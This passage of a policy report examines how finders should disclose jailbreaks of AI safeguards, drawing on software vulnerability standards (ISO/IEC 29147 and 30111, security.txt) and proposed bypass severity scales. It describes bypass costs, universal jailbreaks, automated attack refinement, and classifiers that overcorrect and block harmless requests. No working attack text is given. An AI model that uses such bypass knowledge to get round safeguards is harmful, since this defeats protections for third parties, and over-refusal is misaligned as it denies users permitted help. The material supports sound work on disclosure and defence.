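| BUSBY's stockpile (Ablon and Bogart) | 5.7% | 1.4% | 0.87% |
| Chrome (Herr and colleagues) | 10.2% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
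| Android (Herr and colleagues) | 21.9% | 5.9% | 20.2% |

For Chrome and Android, the formula understates the risk by a factor of more than three. Over 60% of their rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. One likely reason is that several people quickly find the easy flaws, while the hard ones stay hidden. But people also stop reporting a flaw once the patch is out, so the apparent slowdown in rediscoveries is partly due to how Herr and colleagues collected the data. Either way, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 60 removes less risk than the formula implies, because so much of the risk comes early.

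The formula also assumes that nobody else knows about the flaw on day zero. If an attacker already knows about it with probability q, the risk becomes 1 − (1 − q)exp(−rT). With q at 10% and the lower rediscovery rate, the 90-day risk is about 11%, and most of that risk existed before the finder told anyone.

The formula also doesn't account for who the second finder is. Another honest researcher who reports the flaw does no harm, and an attacker still has to turn the flaw into a working exploit. Ablon and Bogart found that BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to develop an exploit. They needed a week or less for nearly a third of the exploits and more than 90 days for a tenth.

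Finally, finders may not be independent of one another. A new tool or a well-publicised discovery can lead many people to examine the same code at once, and AI has made this a much bigger concern.

### How has AI changed the timing?

Both sets of rediscovery data end by 2017, long before AI models could find serious flaws on their own. If thousands of people ask the same few models to examine the same program, they will probably find many of the same flaws. That would make rediscovery more common, but there is still no comparable measurement for AI-driven bug finding to show by how much. The Chrome data offer a small precedent. Herr and colleagues counted it as a genuine rediscovery when two parties found the same flaw with the same automated tool, reasoning that attackers are more likely to have a tool that is widely available.

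The evidence that AI shortens the time from patch to exploit is better, though still indirect. Recovering a flaw from its patch is a form of reverse engineering. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure project disclose.io, reports that in UK AISI's April 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds, at a cost of $1.73, to solve a reverse-engineering challenge that took a human expert about 12 hours. The model also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts.

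The speed-up could be smaller for real products, which are messier than a test challenge, or larger with the stronger models OpenAI has released since. But Project Zero waits 30 days after a patch to publish the technical details because it assumes that working out the flaw without them takes effort. If a cheap model can do it in an afternoon, withholding the details protects users much less, and how quickly they install the patch matters more.

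Reports have also increased, with submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. In April, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, stopped routinely adding severity scores and other details to every entry. It now prioritizes flaws known to be under attack and flaws in critical software or software that the federal government uses. About 29,000 older entries are no longer scheduled for this work. AI probably accounts for some of the increase in submissions, but it is hard to say how much because they had already grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

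Faster rediscovery favours a shorter embargo, but a vendor with a long queue of reports may need more time for each one. Publishing more flaws at once could also be especially harmful if attackers still do best when defenders are busy. AI may help vendors write patches faster, but customers still have to install them.

One answer is to vary the deadline instead of shortening it for everyone. Herr and colleagues suggested in 2017 that vendors should move fastest on software whose flaws other people tend to rediscover quickly, and give themselves more time elsewhere. Today, the deadline might be shorter when a widely available model can find the flaw if pointed at the program, since there is then little reason to assume that only one person has found it.

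Formal deadlines have changed less than the technology, and Project Zero has kept its 90+30 policy. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act introduced much shorter limits in September, including an early warning within 24 hours, but these cover manufacturers' reports of flaws that attackers are already exploiting, not publication by finders. *Policy Pulse* urged companies in May to decide on a disclosure window for universal bypasses before a surge in reports forced them to.

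### Which findings could apply to model safeguards?

The argument about incentives carries over best. If someone uses a bypass to help build a weapon, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers, so the developer may bear an even smaller share of the harm than a software vendor does. In the simple model above, a developer that bore one sixteenth of the losses would take four times as long as it should to fix a bypass. But bad publicity or government action after a bypass can also do the developer great harm, as the export controls on Fable 5 showed.

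The 29-day estimate does not apply to AI safeguards. It describes companies shipping patches more than twenty years ago, and no comparable dataset shows when finders reported bypasses, when developers fixed them and whether publication made a difference. The trade-off between speed and quality probably exists for safeguards too, since a hurried classifier update may block many harmless requests or stop only the exact wording in the report.

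Data on attacks after publication are missing too. A developer could use its own logs to count attempts to use a bypass before and after the details were published, but outsiders cannot. For models that people run on their own computers, even the developer would see very little.

The rediscovery formula works for bypasses as well as for software, but nobody has a good value for r, which is how often a second person finds the same bypass. UK AISI needed six hours to find a universal bypass for GPT-5.5, but that figure measures how long a skilled team takes to find any bypass, not r. Even if any determined attacker could soon find a bypass, r could be low, because there may be so many bypasses that two people rarely find the same one.

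Ablon and Bogart suggested that a low rediscovery rate for software flaws may mean that the flaws are hard to find, or that they are so numerous that fixing one gives users only modest protection. For bypasses, the cost of finding one helps distinguish between these explanations. Keeping one method secret does little to protect a model like Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI's toolkit could break for an estimated $58, but it may considerably protect a model that costs thousands of dollars to break.

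Developers that run bug bounties could start to measure r now by publishing how often a second, unconnected person reports the same bypass before the fix, and how many days after the first report. They would first have to agree on what counts as the same bypass. This is harder than in software, where two reports can point to the same faulty line of code, because two people can use the same trick on a model without having a sentence in common.

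## What do ISO/IEC 29147 and its companion standards ask for?

A vendor has to receive a report, check it and start work on a fix before anyone can argue about a publication date. Two standards published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) describe these steps.

### Two standards for vendors

ISO/IEC 29147, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), covers how a vendor receives reports from outsiders and publishes advisories, which tell users about a flaw and what to do about it. ISO/IEC 30111 (2019) covers how the vendor's staff investigate a report, decide how urgent it is and fix the flaw. It also applies to flaws the staff find themselves. A vendor that follows ISO/IEC 29147 must also use ISO/IEC 30111.

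Neither standard binds finders, so a finder who publishes every detail today violates neither. ISO/IEC 29147, which European standards bodies adopted unchanged as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2020), applies only to vendors "who choose to practice vulnerability disclosure". Its term for finders is "reporters". Anyone can be a reporter, including hobbyists, governments and rival vendors, even if someone else discovered the flaw first.

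The standards don't bind vendors unless a law or contract refers to them. The UK has such a law for connected consumer products like smart doorbells. Manufacturers must tell people how to report security issues, and according to DSIT, the government's technology department, they can meet this duty by following three paragraphs of ISO/IEC 29147 on the ability to receive reports, acknowledgement and continuing communication. None of them covers how quickly the manufacturer must fix a problem. In the United States, NIST based its recommendations for federal agencies on the two standards, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* page.

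The standard costs 179 Swiss francs, so a finder who wants to quote it to an unresponsive vendor has to buy it first. ISO once waived the fee for an earlier edition, as iTnews reported in *ISO vulnerability disclosure standard now free*. Kate Moussouris, a security researcher, and Art Manion of CERT/CC had asked ISO to make it free because they thought more vendors would then adopt it.

### A revision that may reach finders

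Both standards are under revision. The responsible working group, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, recommended the revision in *WG 3 Recommendation Kunming September 2025 V10* (2025). It also proposed that both standards apply to "everyone" instead of only to vendors. The group reasoned that legislation and customer pressure had made disclosure mandatory, when it used to be optional, and that vendors are not the only ones who handle flaws.

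By March 2026 the group was merging the two standards into one document. Its *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Nurnberg March 2026* cites new European rules, including the Cyber Resilience Act, as a reason to reconsider the texts. The group's *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* set deadlines of 12 June for an updated draft and 31 July for experts' comments. That draft is numbered 30111, and the group's schedule contains no separate draft of 29147. The group originally planned to circulate a committee draft, the next formal stage, in December 2026 and to publish in December 2028. Vendors will probably keep using the 2018 and 2019 editions for some time.

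It is unclear how far the revision will apply to finders. ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes*, the merged draft, is meant for "anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities". But the scope registered in October 2025 for ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability disclosure processes*, the planned successor to 29147, still opens with requirements for vendors and only later extends to anyone who practises disclosure. Compliance with the final text will be voluntary, but a developer could write any duties for finders into its bug bounty rules, or cite them publicly against a finder who published early. Finders therefore have some reason to comment on the drafts, which they can do through their national standards bodies.

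The same working group is also drafting standards for evaluating the security of AI systems, but these do not cover how to disclose failures.

### From first contact to credit

In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Vendors must meet every requirement to claim conformance, and they can adapt the rest to their needs. An annex to ISO/IEC 29147 lists all the requirements and recommendations.

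**Policy and contact.** A vendor's disclosure policy must contain only one thing, the vendor's preferred way of being contacted. ISO/IEC 29147 recommends six more elements:

- what to put in a report;
- how to send it securely;
- what communication the reporter can expect;
- which products or problems the policy covers;
- how the vendor will publish its findings;
- how it will recognise the reporter.

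Legal considerations and a disclosure timeline are optional parts of the policy. A policy containing only a working email address would therefore meet the requirement, although it would not address lawsuits or disclosure dates, which are likely to be a finder's main worries. The standard also recommends that vendors write the policy before they start taking reports.

In *ISO/IEC 29147*, a summary of the standard for the security firm Fluid Attacks, Felipe Ruiz lists email, web forms and issue trackers as possible channels for receiving reports, and says the vendor should make them as secure as it can. The vendor should ask for the affected product, the type of weakness, its cause and severity, and some evidence. It should also expect reports that lack most of this, since some people find flaws by accident. Ruiz mostly writes "should", even where the standard may be stricter, so the summary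 is more useful for learning what each step involves than whether it is compulsory.

The vendor should acknowledge the report quickly and tell the reporter whether it has begun to investigate, needs more information or considers the report irrelevant. It should then send updates. Ruiz warns that frustrated reporters may publish wherever they like.

**Verification.** ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work from this stage on. The vendor confirms that the flaw is real, identifies the affected products and looks for the root cause, asking the reporter for more proof if necessary. According to Ruiz, in *ISO/IEC 30111*, the vendor can stop if the report is a duplicate, has no security implications, or concerns an obsolete product or another vendor's product. If the product is another vendor's, it should tell that vendor. It should tell the reporter the result either way. When there are several flaws to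 handle, the vendor "may" consider the potential impact, the likelihood of an attack and the number of users affected. Because this is optional, vendors can prioritize flaws largely as they see fit.

A vendor's fix can be partial or complete. For a critical flaw, the vendor may release a quick temporary fix or disable the product for a while. The vendor has to balance speed against the testing needed to show that the fix works and creates no new problems. Vendors should also track how quickly they respond and whether their fixes were complete.

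The standard's list of advisory elements includes an identifier, the affected products, the flaw's impact and severity, the remedy and credit to the reporter. If attackers are already using the flaw and there is no fix, the vendor should warn users and suggest temporary protection, but a public warning should leave out details that would help an attacker. Culp proposed something similar in 2001.

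The standards set no fixed number of days for the fix or for publication. The introduction to ISO/IEC 29147 explains that reports are too numerous, and often too incomplete, for a "single, fixed process that applies to every disclosure event". CERT/CC's 45 days and Project Zero's 90 are therefore both compatible with it, as is a vendor policy that sets no date. The standard is much more useful to a finder whose emails go unanswered than to a finder whose vendor replies regularly but never fixes the flaw.

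### security.txt

A published contact helps only if finders can locate it, and on a large company's website it may be several pages deep. The security.txt format solves this with a small text file that every website can keep in the same place, a folder named ".well-known". *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure* (Foudil and Shafranovich, 2022), published as RFC 9116 in the IETF's document series, defines the format.

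The file must contain at least one contact, such as an email address or a web form, and an expiry date, so that finders know when the information may be stale. Foudil and Shafranovich recommend an expiry date less than a year away. Optional lines can link to the company's disclosure policy, an encryption key and a page that credits past reporters, or list the languages its staff prefer.

The file does not give anyone permission to test the company's systems. Any such permission has to come from the policy. The format also has no way to mark one contact for bypasses and another for conventional security flaws, so a finder may end up reporting a bypass to a security team whose programme excludes them. A developer could avoid this by linking to a policy that covers both bypasses and conventional flaws.

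### When the same flaw affects many vendors

A flaw in a shared component may affect dozens of products. If one vendor releases a fix early, attackers can study it and then attack the other vendors' customers. The vendors therefore need to agree on a release date, but each additional company that knows about the flaw makes a leak more likely.

TR 5895 (ISO/IEC, 2022) is a 14-page technical report on applying the two standards when several parties are involved. It distinguishes three roles for vendors: coordinating, mitigating and dependent. If a processor has a flaw, for example, computer makers might depend on the chip company for a permanent fix, and the maker of an operating system might reduce the danger in the meantime. One of the vendors or an outside body may coordinate the work. Technical reports contain guidance, not requirements, so TR 5895 does not oblige any vendor to tell its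 competitors about a flaw.

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of people who handle security emergencies, gives more practical advice. Its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* works through scenarios that range from a flaw that vendors fix before it affects any users to one that becomes public, or that attackers exploit, before there is a fix. Several variants involve ordinary communication failures, such as a finder telling only one vendor about a flaw that also affects others, who never hear about it. FIRST advises vendors to build contacts with one another before they need them and to be ready to act quickly if an embargo breaks.

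The CERT guide gives finders the clearest advice on when to bring in a coordinator. It suggests doing so when the finder is new to disclosure or lacks the time to manage a case, when many vendors are involved, when there is a dispute or communication has broken down, or when the flaw could have serious consequences, for instance in major infrastructure. Without a coordinator, a student who found a flaw in 40 products would have to find a contact for each, answer each vendor's questions and persuade all the vendors to accept one disclosure date. A coordinator can use existing contacts, and vendors may take its messages more seriously than a stranger's.

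A coordinator adds little when a flaw affects only one product and the vendor responds to the finder, and involving one means another party knows about the flaw. Coordinators also can't make a vendor write a fix. CERT/CC's main leverage is its publication deadline, so a finder who wants more control over the publication date should ask about the coordinator's policy before sharing the report.

### Could a model developer comply?

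A developer that wants to handle reports of bypasses under the two standards first needs to know whether a bypass counts as a vulnerability. ISO/IEC 29147 defines a vulnerability as behaviour by a product or service that "violates an implicit or explicit security policy". The definition includes services, so it can cover a model offered through a website or to business customers, and it does not require a mistake in the code. If the developer's security policy prohibits the model from helping anyone make a chemical weapon, a bypass that produces such help fits the definition fairly well.

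But the developer writes its own disclosure policy and could leave bypasses out of its scope. It could also treat its rules about harmful answers as content rules rather than security rules, and the standard would then offer little guidance on bypasses. A company might therefore follow ISO/IEC 29147 carefully for conventional security flaws while rejecting every bypass report, so a finder cannot infer how a company handles bypasses from its claim to follow the standard.

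The table assumes that the developer does include them.

| What the standards cover | Could the developer do it today? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and disclosure policy | Yes | None, if the policy names bypasses |
| Receiving, tracking and acknowledging reports | Yes | None |
| Keeping the reporter informed | Yes | None |
| Verification | Partly | The model may answer differently each time, and duplicates are hard to define |
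| Remedy | Partly | A safeguard update may block the reported wording but not a variation on it |
| Affected products in an advisory | Not by version number alone | Safeguards can change while the model's name stays the same |
| Identifier in an advisory | Only with its own numbering | Software catalogues don't fit bypasses well |
| Getting the remedy to users | Yes for a hosted model | Copies that people have downloaded |
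| Credit | Yes | None |
| Telling other affected vendors | Yes | It needs contacts at rival companies |

The clauses on dealing with people who report vulnerabilities apply to AI almost unchanged. A developer needs no new research to publish a contact address, reply within a few days and credit the person who reported the problem, so the novelty of AI is a weak excuse for doing none of these things.

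Most of the difficulty comes from the clauses about the flaw itself. A software advisory typically lists the affected version and the patched version, so users can check which one they have. With an AI model, readers could not tell from "5.2" alone whether a bypass affects Fable, Mythos or both, because their safeguards differ. The developer can also update a classifier overnight without renaming anything. A more useful advisory would give the model, the safeguard that failed and the period during which the bypass was known to work. The standard appears to allow this, but developers would have to agree on a format for outsiders to compare advisories.

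ISO/IEC 29147 defines a remediation as any change to a product or service that removes or mitigates a vulnerability, so it need not be a software patch. Retraining the model would count, as would adding a classifier or making an existing one stricter. Banning the account that used the bypass is less clearly a remediation, since the service stays the same for everyone else. Testing is the harder problem, because the developer can show that the reported text no longer works but cannot try every rewording. It therefore often won't know whether it has fixed the flaw or only one example of it. A cautious developer could describe the remedy as partial, which ISO/IEC 30111 allows.

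Identifiers let people be sure that they are discussing the same flaw. In software, they usually come from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a shared public catalogue. An AI developer can easily number its own bypass reports, but a second developer can't use those numbers to recognise the same technique in its own queue. A shared identifier would be most valuable for bypasses that work on more than one developer's models.

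Another, less obvious problem with advisories is their audience. ISO/IEC 29147 is meant to reduce the risk to users of a vendor's products. A browser flaw endangers the browser's users, who can learn from an advisory that they need to update. When a chatbot has a bypass, its users are mostly safe and have nothing to install, and some of the readers most interested in the advisory may be people who want to use the bypass. Businesses that have built products on the model are an exception, since they may want to add a filter or watch their logs. So are governments and independent evaluators, who may want to know how often safeguards fail. The developer could send these readers the technical details privately and publish only a short notice, and ISO/IEC 29147 allows advisories with a limited audience.

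Models that people can download resemble ordinary software in that each release is a fixed file, so an advisory can identify the affected versions. But releasing a fix is much less effective, because users can keep the old version, and someone who wants dangerous help has a strong reason to do so. The developer can follow every step in the standard by publishing a safer version and an advisory recommending it, yet the bypass will still work for the people the developer was worried about.

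## How does a safeguard bypass differ from a software vulnerability, and how is its severity judged?

A bypass may meet ISO/IEC 29147's definition of a vulnerability, but the definition doesn't help a developer check a report, choose a remedy or decide how urgent the case is. Software teams have long-standing practices for these tasks, though some don't suit bypasses, mainly because a safeguard has to judge requests, while a typical software flaw is a mistake in code.

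### What should the model have done?

A program that lets a stranger read another customer's files is clearly faulty, but the right response to a request is often more debatable and can depend on who is asking. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and should not block. It prohibits help with ransomware, which benefits attackers far more than defenders. It classifies exploit development as "high-risk dual use". Security professionals do this work with their clients' permission, but nothing in a request proves they have it, so Anthropic blocks it for everyone. Scanning public systems is "low-risk dual use", which the classifiers often allow, though they still block a large fraction of it. Debugging and installing patches are benign, so a block there is probably an error.

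These boundaries also change over time. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws only when other widely available models could not find them, so a competitor's new release can change what Fable 5 should refuse. According to the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic now allows some vulnerability discovery that Fable 5 blocked. A finder could therefore report a bypass of one model, only for its successor to give the same answer without a bypass.

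Without an agreed specification, a finder and a developer can disagree about whether a model's output shows a failure. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers one such dispute, over a claimed Fable 5 bypass. Software vendors also sometimes insist that a reported flaw is a feature, but the finder can usually answer by showing what an attacker could do with it. Showing the output of a bypass may not resolve a dispute about whether that output was dangerous.

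### A bypass that works one time in ten

A model may give a forbidden answer once and then refuse the identical request, so Gray Swan reports the chance that an attempt succeeds instead of a pass or a fail. Some software exploits are also unreliable, but the faulty code is there on every run.

Suppose a bypass works on 10% of tries and each try is independent. A developer that tests it ten times has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of seeing no successes, and might close the report as impossible to reproduce. It would need 29 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. Checking a fix can take even more tries, since a hundred refusals in a row are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of nearly 3%. So a finder should report both the number of tries and the number of successes, and a developer that rejects a report should do the same.

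A single failure isn't always worth reporting. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, give the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some emails. Telling the vendor about one missed email achieves little, but an easy method for getting any email past the filter is worth reporting. Other failures are unacceptable to a developer even once. Detailed help with a chemical weapon is presumably one of these, and a low success rate offers little protection because an attacker can try again.

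Cattell and colleagues also warn that statistics can give either side an unfair advantage. A finder can assemble a damning set of examples from a system that works well overall, and a vendor can reject a valid report by saying that the system's error rates are normal, a claim outsiders can't check.

### Quick to fix, at a cost to other users

The biggest advantage hosted models have over installed software is in repair, because a safeguard bypass can be fixed without customers installing anything. After Amazon's researchers reported their technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked it in over 99% of cases, a result that CAISI verified, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a July 2026 article for security practitioners. Anthropic had taken the model offline on 12 June and announced its return on 30 June. Even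 with the negotiations in Washington, that was much faster than the 52 days vendors averaged in 2021 to fix flaws reported by Project Zero. But Anthropic was handling an emergency with its main product switched off, so the case is a poor guide to how fast a company would handle an ordinary report.

All online services share this advantage, but as Cattell and colleagues point out, nobody outside the company can reproduce a problem once the company has fixed it. A finder who expects to publish later should therefore record the date, the model and the results before sending the report.

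The fix also causes problems, mainly for people who did nothing wrong. CNAS observes that developers defending against strong attacks often have to overcorrect and catch harmless requests as well. When the Resilient Cyber writer asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks while researching the July article, the classifier switched the conversation to the older Opus 4.8.

Even a classifier with a small error rate blocks many harmless requests, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of those but also blocks 1% of the rest will stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. A software patch can break things too, but a vendor doesn't normally expect it to inconvenience a hundred customers for every attack it prevents.

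A developer under pressure to fix a reported bypass could do so by making its model much less useful, and a test that counted only harmful answers would still score the model as safer. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, including under common forms of attack. Scoring a model this way before and after a fix would show whether the developer had improved the safeguard or only made it stricter.

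### Variants that survive

Fixing a faulty line of code usually removes the flaw permanently. A classifier learns from examples to separate acceptable requests from unacceptable ones, and CNAS explains that the boundary it learns is always an approximation. Better examples make the classifier more accurate, but it will still accept some harmful requests. Attackers have also become better at finding these requests. In February 2026, UK AISI developed an automated method that refines an attack using only the model's visible responses, so it works on models whose inner workings are secret.

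In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can resist every possible hostile request, according to Resilient Cyber. The proof establishes that a bypass always exists, but not how much effort it takes to find one, which matters more for disclosure. CNAS reports that in January 2026, testers spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on a set of Anthropic's defences and found some narrower bypasses but no universal one.

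Injection attacks, where an attacker hides commands in what should be ordinary input, are a comparable problem in software. Developers have made these attacks harder but have never eliminated the category, and they still accept reports of new examples.

### Are bypasses fixable enough to report?

Google, by contrast, excludes bypasses from its vulnerability disclosure programme and relies on the reporting buttons in its products instead. Its reason is that fixing bypasses "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" (quoted in Barton-Cooper and Gleave). This is a reasonable concern. Finders who use a disclosure programme expect a fix within weeks or months, and a company that thinks a real solution will take years of research may not want to promise one. It could also end up paying staff to read hundreds of rewordings of a weakness it already knows about.

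Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defensive methods can block a whole class of bypasses after seeing only a few examples. The Fable 5 repair is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the 99% figure covers only the reported technique, not related ones. FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison is more persuasive. It found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was far cheaper to break than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* presented these results with a minimum standard for safeguards that uses only defences developers already run in production. Gleave leads FAR.AI, so this is not independent support, but it suggests that Google could have closed much of the gap by adopting what its competitors had already built.

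Google is right that bypasses as a category will take years of work, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that a company can often deal with a particular one quickly. Software vendors have likewise struggled with memory errors for decades, and they still fix each serious one that someone reports. Google's argument is a good reason to turn away reports of minor oddities but a poor reason to refuse a report of a universal bypass. Even if retraining had to wait, the company could search its logs for people already using the method and ban their accounts.

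If bypasses take years to fix, there is also less reason for an embargo, which is meant to give the developer time to fix the problem. But there is more reason never to publish the working text, since attackers could use it for years.

### Programmes and processes designed for bypasses

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took a more hopeful view in September 2025. Their joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, looked at how far software vulnerability disclosure could help with AI safeguards. According to Professional Security, they started from the NCSC's vulnerability disclosure toolkit and drew on UK AISI's experience of evaluating safeguards and judging a Gray Swan contest. They suggested principles for what they called Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes.

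Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* sets out the main principles. The developer should define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. Before inviting outsiders, it should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing a conversation.

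The two agencies hoped that such programmes would keep safeguards effective after release and encourage responsible disclosure. They also warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, that a developer needs sound basic security first, and that a programme does not by itself make a model safer. These conditions are sensible, but none obliges a developer to fix anything. The agencies left several harder questions for further research, including what incentives to offer, how to mitigate reported weaknesses, how to handle attacks that transfer between models, and how public the programmes should be. They also asked how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where the model is deployed.

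A year earlier, Cattell of AI Village, a community of AI security researchers, and Ghosh and Kaffee of Hugging Face had concluded that software disclosure needed bigger changes. They proposed "coordinated flaw disclosure", which would cover biased or unreliable behaviour as well as security problems. They defined a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design", so the process depends on someone having written down that intent and scope.

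Their proposal had four parts:

- developers would extend their model cards, the documents that describe a model, to state what it is for and what it should not do;
- that scope would expand if people commonly used the model in ways the developer had not foreseen;
- an automated process would help to verify reports;
- an independent panel would settle disputes.

The panel had a precedent in the CVE catalogue. The Apache Software Foundation, for example, handles flaws in its own projects, but a finder who disagrees with its decision can appeal to MITRE, which manages the catalogue. But CVE had handled machine learning awkwardly. When researchers found a way past a malware detector made by the company Cylance, CERT/CC published a note about it, but the flaw never received a CVE number.

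The 2024 proposal looks most useful today for its emphasis on developers putting their intent in writing. Anthropic's list of what Fable 5 should block is close to the documentation that Cattell and colleagues wanted, at least for cybersecurity, and it gives finders something definite to cite. But Anthropic wrote the list alone and can change it, and its severity scale has no equivalent of the proposal's independent panel.

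### Anthropic's severity scale

Software teams usually rate the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Safeguard bypasses had no common scale in June 2026, when a dispute over how serious one was led the US government to restrict Fable 5. Anthropic then began to draft a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Glasswing security programme, so that developers could prioritise new findings and give governments consistent descriptions of the risk.

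The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, an early draft, has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor first scores the bypass on four axes.

| Axis | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused |
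| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it confidential | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

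Capability gain depends on how much the output would help someone who already knows about hacking, whereas ease of weaponisation depends on how skilled the attacker must be at using language models. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick the two good answers out of twenty is still supplying much of the expertise.

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the bypass CJS-0, however broad, easy or famous it is. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic may raise this level if it seems too low for the danger, but may not lower it. Reasons for raising it include a bypass with no fix in prospect, a bypass that becomes more dangerous in combination with other known ones, and an especially harmful output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.

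The freedom to raise a level is necessary because adding scores can rank a dangerous bypass below a minor one. A secret bypass that is awkward to use but yields one devastating exploit gets the maximum of four points for capability gain, but may get none on the other three axes. A well-known trick that gives attackers only slight help can get a higher total by scoring well on those three.

Discoverability is also unusual because it depends partly on what the finder does. A technique scores zero on this axis if a trusted finder keeps it private and gets the maximum score once it is on social media, so publishing a bypass can raise its severity rating. This is defensible as a measure of present danger, but it could tempt a developer to treat a private report as less urgent than a public one. A score of zero also understates the danger if someone else is likely to find the same bypass soon.

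### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, to explain why a bypass's severity depends on what other tools can do. It imagines three cases in which a bypass gets a model to find the flaw. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find it at the time, so the bypass counts as severe. The third is set today, when the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. Although the model does the same thing in this case, the capability gain is zero, so the bypass is rated CJS-0.

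*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two more of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a bypass that produces a simple database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

CVSS has no similar adjustment for what competing products do. A vulnerability in one browser is just as dangerous to its users if another browser has one too. With a bypass, the potential victims are mostly people outside the conversation, and an attacker who can already get the same help elsewhere gains little. Anthropic relied on this argument in June. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's tests showed that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the work that had alarmed the government.

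The argument has a weakness when several developers use it at once. If five models have poor safeguards, each developer can point to the other four and say that its bypass adds nothing. All five reports might then be rated CJS-0, and nobody would have an urgent reason to fix anything. Comparing each bypass only with legitimately available tools, excluding other models' safeguard failures, would avoid this.

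### Later proposals

The industry seems to be moving towards a shared severity scale. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style rating for bypasses (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of the axes in Anthropic's draft.

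OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities that also covers problems such as tampering with training data. The system was at version 0.8 when Resilient Cyber recommended OWASP as the most natural organization to host a bypass scale. The writer discloses being a founding member of the OWASP project.

### How CNAS and Transluce sort bypasses

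A few days before Anthropic published its draft, CNAS had proposed four axes of its own for the US government to use.

- **Universality** runs from a single prompt, through many prompts in one domain, to many prompts across several domains.
- **Depth** is about whether the bypass works for one question and answer, for a longer conversation or for a long task that the model carries out as an agent.
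- **Unlocks** covers how dangerous the resulting content is, from material that is already available to severe harm that would otherwise be out of reach.
- **Diffusion** measures how many people can get or reproduce the bypass, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

CNAS's "unlocks" axis corresponds to Anthropic's "capability gain", and its "diffusion" axis overlaps with "discoverability". Its most useful addition is "depth". CNAS notes that UK AISI found a bypass of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, but took days to extend it to longer tasks with tools. An attacker who wants a model to run an entire intrusion needs a bypass that works on those longer tasks. CNAS doesn't combine its axes into a single score, which makes them harder to misuse but also harder to use for ranking a queue of reports.

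CNAS's axes also apply to any domain, while Anthropic's draft covers only cyberattacks. A bypass that gets a model to help with a biological weapon therefore has no CJS level, even though it might be far more dangerous than most bypasses that have one.

The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* published in August 2026 by Transluce, a non-profit AI evaluator, sorts findings into two categories instead of scoring them. To count as a "security vulnerability", a finding must be reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable, it must be able to cause concrete harm in the near term by giving malicious users meaningful help, and it must have a specific, feasible fix. Transluce counts only a small minority of safeguard weaknesses as security vulnerabilities, such as universal bypasses and those that unlock serious cyber or biological capabilities. It generally tells the developer about these before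 the public.

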